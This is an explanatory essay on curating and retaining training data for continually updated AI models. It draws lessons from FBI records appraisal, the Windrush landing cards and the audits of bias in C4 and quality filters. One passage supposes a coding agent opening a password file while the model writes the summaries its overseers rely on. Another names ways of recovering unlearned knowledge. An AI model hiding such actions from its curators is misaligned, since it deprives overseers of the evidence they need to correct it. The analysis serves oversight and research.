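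Removed knowledge can return even without more training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests three ways of recovering it: sampling many answers instead of taking only the most likely one, repeating key words in the question, and quantization, in which developers round the weights to make a model cheaper to run. Unlearning may change the weights so slightly that rounding erases the difference and restores the original model, so a company could accidentally undo its own removal by quantizing the model.

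A model that keeps learning also trains again within hours, on data that may resemble what the company removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar syntax, the grammatical form of sentences, as a hidden cause of removed material coming back. If that is right, a filter that blocks only the removed subject won't be enough to prevent this.

Making a model resist relearning can also make it worse at learning new tasks. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tests whether removed knowledge stays out during further fine-tuning and whether the model can still learn new tasks, and found that two versions could have similarly low relearning while one was substantially worse at learning anything new. A company with a continually learning product would not want that version. For now, approximate unlearning is more useful as a temporary repair while the company prepares a proper one.

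### A bad batch, 48 updates back

Suppose a company updates its coding assistant every five hours, and one batch of user ratings includes thousands from an automated script that accepted every suggestion, so the model got credit for careless code. By the time staff discover this ten days later, the company has made 48 updates, counting the one that used the bad batch.

The company can restore the checkpoint from before that batch within hours, but it would lose what the model learned from 47 other batches. To keep that learning, it has to train the old checkpoint on those batches again. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that this can be done exactly if the company prepared for it. Abdullah X trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights while recording every detail of the process, then repeated the training without certain examples. The result matched a separately run reference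 model in every weight.

This works best when the bad data is recent and in one place. If unwanted examples are scattered at random through one pass of training, the company has to restart from before the earliest one. For *m* examples, the expected share of training to repeat is about *m*/(*m* + 1), or half for one example and 95 per cent for 20. In one of Abdullah X's experiments, removing a random 5 per cent of the data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. Here the bad ratings all arrived in one batch, so the company has to repeat only the last ten days. If training takes two hours of each five-hour cycle, repeating the 47 batches will take 94 hours, or almost four days.

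To do this cleanly, the company must already have stored the following.

| What to store | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint from just before the bad batch, with the training software's internal state | It is the last model that had not learned from the script |
| The 47 later batches, with each record's source and the checkpoint that the user was reacting to | Staff need to reuse the good data and find any that the fault affected |
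| The order of the examples, the random settings and the size of each step | Changing any of these produces a different model |
| Every version of the software, filters and scoring rules | The same reaction may get a different score under a newer rule |
| The replay data and safety examples used in each update | Without them, the repeated training could cause forgetting |
| The tests, and each checkpoint's results | They show when the fault appeared and whether it has gone |
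| A list of memory notes, datasets and other models made with the 48 faulty checkpoints | Any of these could bring the fault back |

The records of the process take little space. In Abdullah X's largest experiment, they came to about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes, so the starting checkpoint and the 48 that followed would fill about 10 terabytes, not counting the training software's internal state. A company that can afford to train such a model can afford this storage. It could also keep every checkpoint for two weeks and then one a day for several months. If it found an older fault, it would lose at most a few extra updates.

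Even perfect records don't fully solve the problem, because users in the 47 later batches were reacting to a model that had already learned from the script. They may have rejected careless code that the repaired model would never write, and their reactions provide little information about the code it would write instead. Repeating the training exactly, but without the bad batch, shows what the same later data would have done, even though that data would have been different if the bad batch had never been used.

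The company should therefore decide afresh whether to admit each of the 47 batches. Data that doesn't depend on the assistant's behaviour, such as new documentation or human-written safety examples, can go straight back in. For the ratings, staff could check how far the assistant's behaviour had changed by each checkpoint and leave out the days when it had changed most. Reactions to a different checkpoint also make training harder, as Jackson and colleagues warn, so it will sometimes be better to restore the old checkpoint and collect fresh ratings for a few days.

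The method also has practical limits. Abdullah X trained each model on a single processor, whereas companies use thousands at once, and he doesn't claim that the result carries over. The method also works only if the developer has kept these records from the start.

### Keeping evidence and deleting it

Much of what the company needs for a repair is users' words and code, which privacy law may require it to delete. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw their consent. The right doesn't apply where a company needs the data for legal claims, where EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or, in some cases, where an archive holds it in the public interest. These exceptions don't cover keeping old batches just in case a model goes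 wrong.

A court can also order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this legal hold would force it to break its privacy commitments to people with no part in the case, but a second judge upheld the order in June.

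The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and the court approved this in October. OpenAI could resume its normal deletion of new conversations from 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside as evidence. These included conversations that users had deleted in the previous few months and assumed were gone.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its data for the publishers' work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The court had still not ruled in the main case in early November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

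A company can reduce the conflict by storing the record of a decision separately from the data. In Abdullah X's system, staff can erase an example's text and leave an empty slot in the training plan. If the company repeats the training, the software skips that slot, so the new model learns nothing from the erased text. The slot still needs a label, and a label that identifies the user may itself be personal data, so he suggests coded labels that only someone with a key can connect to a person.

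Old checkpoints are harder to deal with because a model may have memorised some of its training text, so a checkpoint kept for audit can contain a copy of something that a user asked the company to erase. Deleting old checkpoints on a fixed date removes those copies, but the current model's weights were built on those checkpoints and may still contain the text. The company could limit this by returning to an early checkpoint every few months and retraining it on the data it is still allowed to use. That would be expensive, and the law has not clearly settled whether erasure requires it, a question that Abdullah X leaves open.

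Deleting records quickly can harm the people it is meant to protect. A customer who loses work because of a faulty update may need the logs to prove it, just as Caribbean migrants to Britain later needed the Windrush landing cards, which officials had destroyed partly on data-protection grounds. A company that deletes records of a fault to protect its users' privacy also protects itself, so someone outside the company should approve the deletion dates, as the Archivist of the United States does for federal agencies.

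## How have appraisal decisions gone wrong?

Outside approval protects records only if the approver knows what is in them. Like any US agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) needed the National Archives' permission to destroy its files. For more than thirty years, the Archives gave that permission based mostly on the FBI's own descriptions of the files. Historians, journalists and people the FBI had investigated eventually sued both agencies, and a judge made the archivists examine the files themselves.

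### Approving destruction unseen

FBI field offices do most of the investigating and send reports to headquarters in Washington, so a single case can produce several files. In 1945 the bureau asked to destroy old files from field offices that had closed. The archivist in charge of Justice Department records looked at 20 of the files, and the National Archives agreed. A year later, after seeing more samples, the Archives let the bureau destroy files on closed investigations from any field office once the files were 25 years old. According to *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (Steinwall, 1986), the FBI had chosen the samples, and archivists did not examine its files again until 1978.

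The archivists relied on the FBI's assurance that headquarters already held everything that mattered in the field files, as copies or in summary. They couldn't check this because J. Edgar Hoover, the director until 1972, let no outsider see raw files. When the two agencies drew up a new retention plan at the end of the 1960s, the FBI let the archivists look only briefly at its list of files to keep, and didn't give them a copy until 1976.

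The assurance was partly true. Headquarters received what it needed to direct investigations, but usually not surveillance logs, wiretap records or informants' exact words. A field office's files on a subject were typically four or five times as large as those in Washington. Judge Harold Greene, who heard the case, described this in an opinion reproduced in the CIA's *Records Management* (1980). The summaries might be enough for a historian who wanted to know why the bureau had pursued someone, but a person trying to prove that agents had tapped her phone illegally would need the logs.

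The FBI destroyed little until the mid-1970s, when its records were growing by about a filing cabinet a day. The archives then shortened the waiting period before destruction to ten years for many field files, and later to five for criminal investigations. An archives official testified that the bureau destroyed about 710,000 cubic feet of field office material between October 1976 and September 1978. That is more than twice the 300,000 cubic feet that field offices still held in 1979.

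In 1975 the archives approved the destruction of FBI files on cases that had never led to a prosecution. The historian Athan Theoharis gave the example of an espionage case that the Justice Department had dropped because the FBI had gathered evidence illegally. When misconduct ruins a case, the evidence of it ends up in an unprosecuted file, so the rule allowed the destruction of some of the best evidence about the bureau's own behaviour. Cursor's decision to discard invalid tool calls had a similar flaw.

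Some evidence never entered the files. The FBI numbers each document in a case file, so 7-12-4 is the fourth document in the twelfth case of class 7, kidnapping. Removing a document leaves a gap in the numbers. In April 1940 Hoover ordered that memos written only for information go on blue paper, without copies, and stay out of the files. Later versions were pink and carried the words "Do Not File". These memos had no number, so staff could destroy them without leaving a gap. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1982) found that the memos dealt with illegal break-ins and political gossip, but also with ordinary policy discussions.

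A bureau memo from 1966 explains the procedure for a break-in. The agent requested permission in a "Do Not File" memo, then wrote himself a note saying that he had received permission. The office destroyed the note after a superior had seen it.

The FBI also had some say over what counted as a record. In 1950 a Justice Department official advised that whether material was a record depended on how the agency had intended to use it. The bureau then treated wiretap recordings as temporary working material, which it could destroy without asking anyone.

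A company could repeat these mistakes with training data. Suppose the team behind a coding agent tells the curator that its daily summaries contain everything important in the raw work logs, and she lets the team delete the logs after a week. The team created the summaries to check whether tasks succeeded, so they may not mention that the agent opened a password file. If the model writes the summaries, the curator is relying on the system she is supposed to oversee. And if the team can label some data "temporary debugging output", she may never learn that it exists.

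To avoid this, the curator would have to choose raw logs herself and read them before approving any deletion. The software would also have to number every record as soon as the agent produces it, before anyone can decide to leave it out.

### What the judges decided

In 1974 Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act, giving the public a practical way to request FBI files. The writer John Rosenberg asked the bureau's office in Mobile, Alabama, for its files on Clifford Durr, a civil rights lawyer, and learned that the office had destroyed them around the time of his request. The bureau blamed human error. Rosenberg published the story in 1978, and others followed, according to a 1980 American Historical Association article by John Anthony Scott, a historian who joined the lawsuit.

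In 1978, under this pressure, the archives reviewed its earlier decisions. A team compared 76 field office files with their counterparts at headquarters and concluded that the field files did not deserve permanent preservation. The review was meant to test the FBI's description of its records, but the archivists chose only the types of case, and the FBI again picked the files.

The plaintiffs sued in June 1979. They included the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, *The Nation* magazine, several historians, and the sons of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States had executed for espionage conspiracy in 1953. At the trial, archivists testified that they could judge the bureau's plans without seeing the documents. Judge Greene found this "wholly incredible" and wrote that nobody could make such decisions "wholly by remote control". In January 1980 he stopped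 the FBI from destroying any files until archivists and historians had inspected them and he had approved a new plan.

Steinwall says in the archivists' defence that they had largely followed accepted practice. The standard advice in the professional literature was to consider the government's needs first and to work closely with the agency, whose staff knew the records best. The archivists cited Schellenberg, even though his distinction between a record's value to its office and its value to everyone else explains why an agency's opinion isn't enough. Steinwall argues that relying on an agency's description of its own records removes the checks that appraisal needs.

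The government appealed, and the result was mixed. Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983), in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster*, held that the law requires archivists to examine an agency's schedule critically, and allows but does not require them to inspect its files. The FBI's requests of 1975 and 1976 failed completely because they gave almost no reasons; the longer one was about 150 words. The judges accepted that a summary can sometimes replace the original documents, but wanted the agencies to explain why it would be good enough for historians and for people whose rights the FBI had affected.

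The appeal judges found only three faults in a longer 1977 schedule for headquarters files. It did not account for the duty to protect people's legal rights, and it lacked both a good reason for discarding documents labelled transitory and an explanation for exempting 18 classes of file from the usual rules. The judges also rejected Greene's finding that a wish to avoid information requests had improperly influenced this schedule. They said record keepers could hardly be expected to ignore a major new law that would affect their work.

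The appeals court left Greene's order for an inspection in place in this case, except for tax, grand jury and electronic surveillance material, which archivists could see only with the approval of the FBI's director or the president. In general, though, an archivist may approve destruction without opening a file if the agency gives good enough reasons. Requiring reasons is a weak safeguard when the reasons are false. A curator who examined only the written case for a data stream would have the same difficulty, because a careful justification for using customers' ratings can still be wrong about what the ratings measure.

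### A sample the bureau could not choose

More than a year after the injunction, Greene found that the government had done almost nothing to comply, and in June 1981 he set deadlines. A team of 17 from the archives, most with doctorates in American history, had until November to appraise about 25 million case files. In *The FBI Records Appraisal*, Bradsher (1988) calls it the most extensive and expensive appraisal federal archivists had carried out.

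Archivists examined nearly 18,000 files, about 6,000 of them at FBI headquarters and most of the rest in seven field offices. A computer drew up lists of case numbers, which the FBI did not see until the morning of each visit. The archivists went with bureau staff to fetch the files and kept them overnight in cabinets with their own locks. If a file was missing, they took the next higher surviving file for an odd case number and the next lower for an even one. The bureau could still cover informants' names, tax information, grand jury testimony and some wiretap material.

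The archivists recorded each file's size, the kinds of document in it and any sign of sensitive techniques such as wiretapping. They then rated its research potential on a four-point scale. The shares below come from the National Archives and Records Service's counts for 15,901 files.

| Rating | What it meant | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| High | Could stand alone as a historical source | 0.9% |
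| Medium | Added significantly to other sources | 4.9% |
| Low | Useful only alongside similar files | 20.7% |
| None | Too routine to be useful even then | 73.5% |

Of the FBI files the archivists sampled, 26.5 per cent had any research potential. They took this as evidence against the popular belief that FBI files are full of historically valuable material. Two-thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick. But the figure describes the sample better than the FBI's records as a whole, because the team deliberately took extra files from small classes to have enough to judge. It also excludes everything the bureau had already destroyed.

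The ratings were the archivists' predictions of what researchers would want, and they could be checked only against later demand. A different profession might have used a different scale. The team separately noted that about 19 per cent of the files related to possible violations of someone's rights, and a lawyer might want many of those even if a historian saw little value in them.

Thickness was the best single predictor of a high rating. About half of the files with two or more sections (the bureau's term for separate parts of a long file) had high or medium potential, compared with 3.9 per cent of single-section files. However, only 4 per cent of files were that thick. By these percentages, an archive that kept only the thick files would lose about two-thirds of those rated high or medium. A company could similarly use the length of an agent's work logs to decide which to read first,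 but deleting the short ones on that basis would be unwise.

The team also tried to test the old assumption about duplication. It identified 968 headquarters files with a counterpart in one of the seven field offices, but could find fewer than 200 of the counterparts because the rest were gone. In 60 per cent of the pairs it compared, both files got the same rating. This is limited evidence of duplication, since two files can be equally useful and contain different things. Many of the older field files had also survived because the office chose to keep them, so they may not have been typical. The FBI had destroyed most of the files needed to judge whether the destruction was a mistake.

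A company that deletes its rejected training data would have the same problem. Somebody has to examine a sample of what a filter rejected to find out whether it was too strict, so the company has to set that sample aside before it deletes the rest.

Under the archivists' plan, the FBI would permanently keep its policy files at headquarters, all or nearly all the cases in some classes, samples of 1,500 to 5,000 cases from others, and many of the thick files. Because a sample could easily miss a famous case, the archivists also wrote to hundreds of scholars and compiled a list of about 4,000 exceptional cases, with criteria for recognising future ones. They expected to keep about a fifth of the bureau's records, six or seven times the usual share for a federal agency.

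Despite the team's care, the disposition schedule contained 20 substantive errors. The project's director found them by having the plan checked again after submitting it, and the team corrected them. Greene lifted the ban on destruction in September 1986, calling the plan "reasonable", according to The Immanent Frame.

Later critics objected less to the sampling than to what happened afterwards. In 2008 the journalist Alex Heard described asking for the file of John R. Poole, a lawyer connected with the execution of a Black man in Mississippi in 1951. The FBI replied that in 1995, under the court-approved plan, it had destroyed records that might have been relevant. In *How an obscure FBI rule is ensuring the destruction of irreplaceable historical records*, Heard complained that the plan let the bureau discard about 80 per cent of its files without adequate oversight.

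One can partly discount this, since any selective archive will disappoint someone looking for a minor figure. His objection to the final check is harder to dismiss. According to an excerpt in Free Government Information's *Criticism of FBI records retention and destruction*, when a case has been closed for 25 years, one or two people inside the FBI look at any file not marked permanent and decide whether it matters, with no archivist involved. So although the court had put outsiders in charge of the rules, the bureau's own staff still applied them to each file. The excerpt also cites an estimate that the bureau destroyed 250 million pages between 1986 and 1995.

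The plan also became outdated. The National Archives lists three major updates, the last in 1997, but in 2004 the FBI announced that the rules for its case files had been out of date for more than a dozen years. A data schedule for a model that updates several times a day could go out of date much faster. If outsiders approve it once and the product team then applies it alone, the company may have the weakness that Heard described. The outsiders would need to return regularly, draw their own sample of recent decisions and check how the team had applied the rules.

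### The Windrush landing cards

Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, destroyed landing cards that its own policies later made much more valuable. The cards, also called registry slips, showed when people had arrived from the Caribbean and elsewhere in the Commonwealth in the 1950s and 1960s. The arrivals became known as the Windrush generation, after a ship that brought several hundred people from the Caribbean in 1948.

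Under the Immigration Act 1971, Commonwealth citizens who had settled in Britain before 1973 could stay permanently, but the government gave many of them no document to prove it. This mattered little until 2012, when ministers began requiring employers, landlords and others to check people's immigration status. People who had lived in Britain since childhood lost jobs, homes and medical care because they couldn't prove their right to be there, and the government wrongly detained or deported some of them.

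In April 2018 a former Home Office employee told *The Guardian* that the department had destroyed the cards in 2010, while closing the office in Croydon, south London, where they were stored in the basement. He said staff had used the cards to confirm arrival dates for people who asked, and had warned managers against destroying them. After the cards were destroyed, staff had to reply that they could find no record of the person.

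The Home Office replied that data-protection law forbade it to keep personal information longer than necessary. It added that a card showed only when someone had entered the country, which did not prove that they had stayed or had any particular immigration status.

That was accurate, but it didn't make the cards worthless. A person in this position had to show that she had arrived before 1973 and had lived in Britain since. A card could prove the first point, and school, tax or medical records might prove the second. The archivists in the FBI case had a category for records like these, which are of little use alone but useful with others. Other records could not fully replace the cards. The UK's National Archives has passenger lists for many ships, but they stop in 1960.

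A 2020 official review by Wendy Williams called the harm to the Windrush generation "foreseeable and avoidable". It traced the harm to decades of immigration legislation, pressure to appear tough on immigration, and a department that knew too little about the history of the people affected and ignored warnings. Keeping the cards would therefore not have prevented the scandal, but it would have helped some people prove their case. The staff who answered their letters were well placed to see this.

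The mistake was to judge the cards by what the department needed in 2010, when few people had to prove their status. A curator could make the same mistake with the safety examples that a company stores for replay. If the current model handled all of them correctly, she might delete them as unnecessary, even though replaying them may be what keeps the model's behaviour from getting worse. Before deleting anything, she could ask its users what they need it for, and consider which future changes in the model, the product or the law might make it useful again.

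The Home Office could have moved the cards to a closed archive instead of destroying them, with access limited to the people named on the cards and officials helping with their claims. Where privacy law allows, a company could keep evidence of what its users agreed to in a similar archive.

### Keeping every tweet

One response to frequent appraisal errors is to keep everything and let someone else choose later. The Library of Congress, the US national library, tried this with Twitter. In April 2010 it announced that the company would donate every public tweet since the service began in 2006, and that new ones would follow.

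By January 2013 the Library had about 170 billion tweets and was receiving about half a billion more each day. Researchers had sent it about 400 requests, but it could not yet give them access. Searching only the tweets from 2006 to 2010 could take 24 hours on its systems, and the Library judged the computing power needed for faster searches too expensive for a public institution.

In December 2017 the Library announced that from the new year it would collect tweets selectively, mainly those about events such as elections and subjects of lasting national interest. It kept the text from the first twelve years but still had no date for opening it to researchers. The Library explained that the volume had grown greatly, tweets were getting longer, and it received only the text. Many tweets by then depended on a picture, a video or a link, so the record would have been incomplete even with the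 text of every tweet.

The Library of Congress's Twitter archive has some value because it preserves a record of Twitter's early years that the Library could not have collected later. But the Library put off deciding what to keep and how people would use it, and the work grew with each year of delay. By the time it began to select, it had more material than it could search.

A company that stores every conversation and work log in case they become useful would have the same trouble, especially if it doesn't record where each one came from. After a fault, staff might have the evidence but no practical way to find it. The company would also hold a lot of private material it had no immediate reason to keep.

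Postponing a decision is more dangerous if the data goes into training in the meantime. A company that can't yet judge a data stream can store it for a limited time but should keep it out of training until someone has made the decision.

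## Whose material do curators leave out?

Curators who apply one sensible rule to every record may leave out the same kinds of people each time, without hiding anything or making an obvious mistake. Random losses do limited harm to the overall picture, but this pattern can remove a whole group from it.

### The archival sliver

Verne Harris joined South Africa's State Archives Service in 1985, under apartheid, and later helped draft the law that replaced the service. In *Claiming Less, Delivering More* (1997), he wrote that even a complete set of the country's records would give only "a sliver of a window" into its experience. Officials destroy some of those records, on purpose or by accident, and archivists choose from the rest. South Africa's National Archives aimed to keep 5 per cent of public records, so researchers received what Harris called "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver".

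In *The archival sliver* (2002), Harris reports that the intelligence service's headquarters deliberately destroyed an estimated 44 tons of records within eight months in 1993, as apartheid was ending. He also describes a bias that didn't require bad intent. In 1990 all 70 professional staff of the State Archives Service were white, and no black person had ever held such a post. Even careful staff with such similar backgrounds were badly placed to notice what they were missing.

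Harris wanted archivists to tell researchers what was missing and how archivists' own decisions had contributed to the gaps. He also came to distrust simple corrections. In a later talk, *Seeing (in) Blindness*, he said that efforts to redress old exclusions had brought new ones. For example, archives had hired more black staff but had hardly begun to make room for African ways of understanding the past.

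The web text used to train language models goes through similar stages. People need time, skills and internet access to publish anything. The software that collects pages follows links and can't get past a password, so it misses much of what people write on social media. Developers then filter the pages it collects. Hegarty (2022), in *Representing Biases, Inequalities and Silences in National Web Archives*, cites Australian survey data in which the people most skilled at producing online content tend to be young, employed, better paid and better educated. Filtering would pass on this imbalance even if it were perfectly fair.

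### When historians changed their questions

From the 1960s, many historians turned from leaders and wars to the lives of women, workers and African Americans. In *Imponderable Matters*, Lockwood (1990) asked whether this shift had changed appraisal at the US National Archives, where she worked. She interviewed seven appraisal staff in early 1989 and read reports in which archivists justified their decisions.

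Fifteen people were then appraising the records of 123 federal agencies, and they still relied mainly on Schellenberg's tests from 1956. Most of those she interviewed agreed that an archivist's own specialty affected which records seemed valuable. An appraiser who knew African American history could see that the absence of black people from a file was significant, while a colleague might not notice the absence. But the staff had no formal way to share such knowledge, and most believed that managers judged them by how many series they processed.

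Lockwood found some decisions that clearly reflected the new history. In 1985 an appraiser kept the minutes of a government committee that chose performers for cultural tours abroad, because they showed that it had avoided African American performers until the mid-1960s. The Cadet Nurse Corps files from the Second World War came closer to being destroyed. In 1961 an archivist thought researchers were unlikely to want the files and judged most of them disposable, but recommended keeping them while the nurses were alive. The files therefore still existed when a doctoral student asked about them in 1984, and four years later the Archives decided to keep most of them permanently.

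She called the overall response "piecemeal". Archivists on the FBI appraisal had a checklist that included race, women, labour and family, but that appraisal took 17 people, more than the entire regular appraisal staff. She wanted a written policy on what the Archives was trying to keep, so that decisions would depend less on which archivist reviewed the records.

Most of the staff Lockwood interviewed thought they were saving the right records. She could neither confirm nor refute this, because the only evidence of what an archivist had destroyed was usually that archivist's own description. An archivist in 1960 who saw no value in women's history would probably not have mentioned women in that description at all. The records in Lockwood's examples all survived, so the examples can't show how often interest in a subject came only after its records had been destroyed.

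### Absences that people choose

Hegarty warns that filling a gap can mean including people who want to be left out. He spent six weeks with the web archivists at the National Library of Australia in 2021. In the files he found a letter from a website's owner, who had let the library copy the site on condition that the catalogue gave only a pseudonym.

The library learned of this wish because it had to ask before copying. A 2016 change in the law lets it copy Australian sites without written permission. This saves a lot of staff time, but it also removes the reason for such a conversation. Hegarty concludes that declining to collect something is sometimes the most respectful choice, and that a larger archive isn't necessarily a more representative one.

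A company that finds few conversations from some community in its training data could make matters worse by collecting more without asking, since members may have opted out because they distrust the company. But this justifies leaving the gap only if people chose to be left out. Someone who publishes a page openly and never learns that a filter discarded it made no such choice, so a curator needs to record whether material is missing because its owner refused or because a rule removed it.

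### A list of bad words

In 2019 Google researchers built C4, a widely used training set, from a crawl of the public web. To remove offensive material, they discarded every page that contained any word on a list. The list was originally used to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset without this step to examine what the list had removed.

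Researchers sorted 100,000 pages rejected from a training dataset into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be rejected. The researchers read a sample of the rejected pages that mentioned "gay" and found that 36 per cent were neither sexual nor offensive.

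The team then used a classifier, trained on tweets and US census data, to estimate each page's variety of English. The list had removed 42 per cent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent for White-aligned English. The rule did not refer to any group, but the listed words were more common in some people's ordinary writing, and the rule removed pages regardless of who used the words or why.

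The exact rates depend on a weak classifier. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked pages that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half, and the proportion was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The bias is probably still real, because a separate tool that looks for grammatical features, such as "he running" for "he is running", found each feature less often after the list was applied.

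### What counts as good writing

A second kind of filter selects for quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for testing the filter because they cover similar subjects in very different places.

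Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local house prices, or for each 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with degrees. But these advantages tend to occur together. The study's estimates imply that a school would score about seven points lower than another if local houses were worth a quarter as much, the percentage of graduates was 30 points lower and the percentage of urban residents was 50 points lower. The study measured scores, not removals, and the local factors explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

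Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The filter also failed to do some things people might expect of a quality test. It gave news from unreliable outlets about the same scores as news from reliable ones, and it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

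OpenAI's developers chose examples of good text, and the classifier learned whatever distinguished those examples from the rest of the web, including the writing habits of the people who wrote them. The classifier could therefore rate rural teenagers' writing as low quality without anyone at OpenAI believing that they write badly.

### Do newer filters do better?

Recent audits generally find the same pattern. Deas and colleagues examined 12 openly available training sets and tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to keep White Mainstream English, the variety common in news and on Wikipedia, than African American English. Two of the other three had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so resemblance to Wikipedia can't fully explain the pattern.

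This test used the same weak classifier to choose its samples. If many of the pages the classifier labelled African American English were really lists of search terms, a good filter should have rejected them. The count of 13 out of 16 is therefore weaker evidence of how filters treat real speech than it appears.

Strict filtering seems to leave very little of the dialect. The classifier found it in 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, but in only 0.0009 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps text judged educational. Developers have used FineWeb-Edu to train released models, including the open model Apertus, which was trained on two versions of it, one with roughly a third of the original text and one with roughly a tenth (*Apertus*, 2025).

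In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied text written about people rather than by them. They ran four filters on sentences from a web crawl and analysed the 72,659 that at least one filter flagged. The table gives the share of these sentences flagged by two of the filters, both word lists.

| Sentences that mention | List of sexual terms | List of slurs |
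|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% |

The list of sexual terms also flagged 61.4 per cent of the sentences about women and 47.3 per cent of those about men. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences about Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1 per cent of those same sentences. A company's choice of filter may therefore decide which group loses the most material. Every sentence in this set had already triggered at least one filter, so the figures don't show how much of all writing about a group the filters would remove.

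Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. For example, one filter had flagged a description of how a wart is examined. The 88.5 per cent figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the team chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students are also a small panel. None of these audits covers the private data of the leading AI companies, or a stream of data that a model learns from after release.

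### What cleaning costs, and what it gains

People whose text a filter removes may get a worse product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that such filtering can limit a model's ability to understand minority dialects. A model can understand a dialect without imitating it, and Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. They also warn that collecting more of a community's writing without its consent could put its members' privacy at risk.

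Removing offensive text can also make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. The models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first. But they represented toxicity more distinctly from other ideas, so a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes could suppress toxicity with less damage to their other abilities. Tice and colleagues' stories about badly behaved AI may have helped later training in a similar way.

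That is an argument against removing all toxic text, provided that the developer carries out the later correction. Without that correction, the model would be more toxic. The experiment also used small models and only one kind of bad material, so it doesn't justify including instructions for making weapons, where the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked well.

Filtering also has clear benefits. *SmolLM2* (2025) credits classifiers with large improvements in the quality of web training data. The C4 word list partly worked as its designers intended. Deas and colleagues' annotators found fewer stereotyped or inappropriate texts in the filtered version than in the unfiltered one. Even so, they judged that 28.9 per cent of the dialect texts left after filtering were inappropriate for a model to produce. Some writers had got past the list by misspelling a word or replacing letters with asterisks.

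The benefits also depend on what developers measure. In the *SmolLM2* experiments, models trained on text selected as educational did better on school-style exams, while those trained on a more conversational dataset did better on tests of common sense. The developers settled on a mixture of 60 per cent educational and 40 per cent conversational text. If none of the tests includes a minority dialect, a filter that removes that dialect will appear to do no harm.

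Filters seem easiest to justify when the unwanted material is specific and the harm is serious. The case is weaker for rude or informal language, because the filter will make many more mistakes and the model needs some experience of how people talk.

### Small biases over many updates

A filter that passes one group's text a little less often may do little harm once. The harm can grow if each round of training data comes from the previous one. Suppose a group wrote a share *s* of the original text, and its text passes at *r* times the rate of everyone else's. After *n* rounds its share is

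*s* × *r*^*n* / (*s* × *r*^*n* + 1 − *s*).

If the group starts with 10 per cent and *r* is 0.8, its share falls to about 3.5 per cent after five rounds, which would take about a day at Cursor's pace. Dodge and colleagues measured rates for African American English that give a ratio of about 0.62, and at that ratio the share would fall to 1 per cent.

This worst case occurs only under particular conditions. The group's share keeps falling if the model generates its own next training set in the proportions it has learned and the filter then screens that text, or if staff repeatedly rank the stored data and discard the lowest scores. Rerunning an unchanged word list over the same documents removes nothing more, because the first pass removed every document that contained a listed word. New material from outside limits the loss. The table shows the group's share when the original mix, in which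 the group makes up 10 per cent, supplies none, half or all of the candidates in each later round.

| Fresh material in each round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Half | 8.2% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| All | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

Fresh data stops the decline but doesn't restore the original share, because the filter still removes too much each time. Fresh data helps for much the same reason that keeping human text limits model collapse, though here the loss comes from a biased filter instead of chance.

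The calculation also assumes that the fresh data stays the same, which may not hold for a product that learns from its users. If an assistant serves one group badly, people in that group may use it less and give fewer reactions, so the next version will have less data from them. The group's share would then fall even if the filter were fair. To separate this effect from the filter's, a curator would need to track each group's share among the product's users, in the incoming data and in the data that enters training.

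### Looking at what the filter rejected

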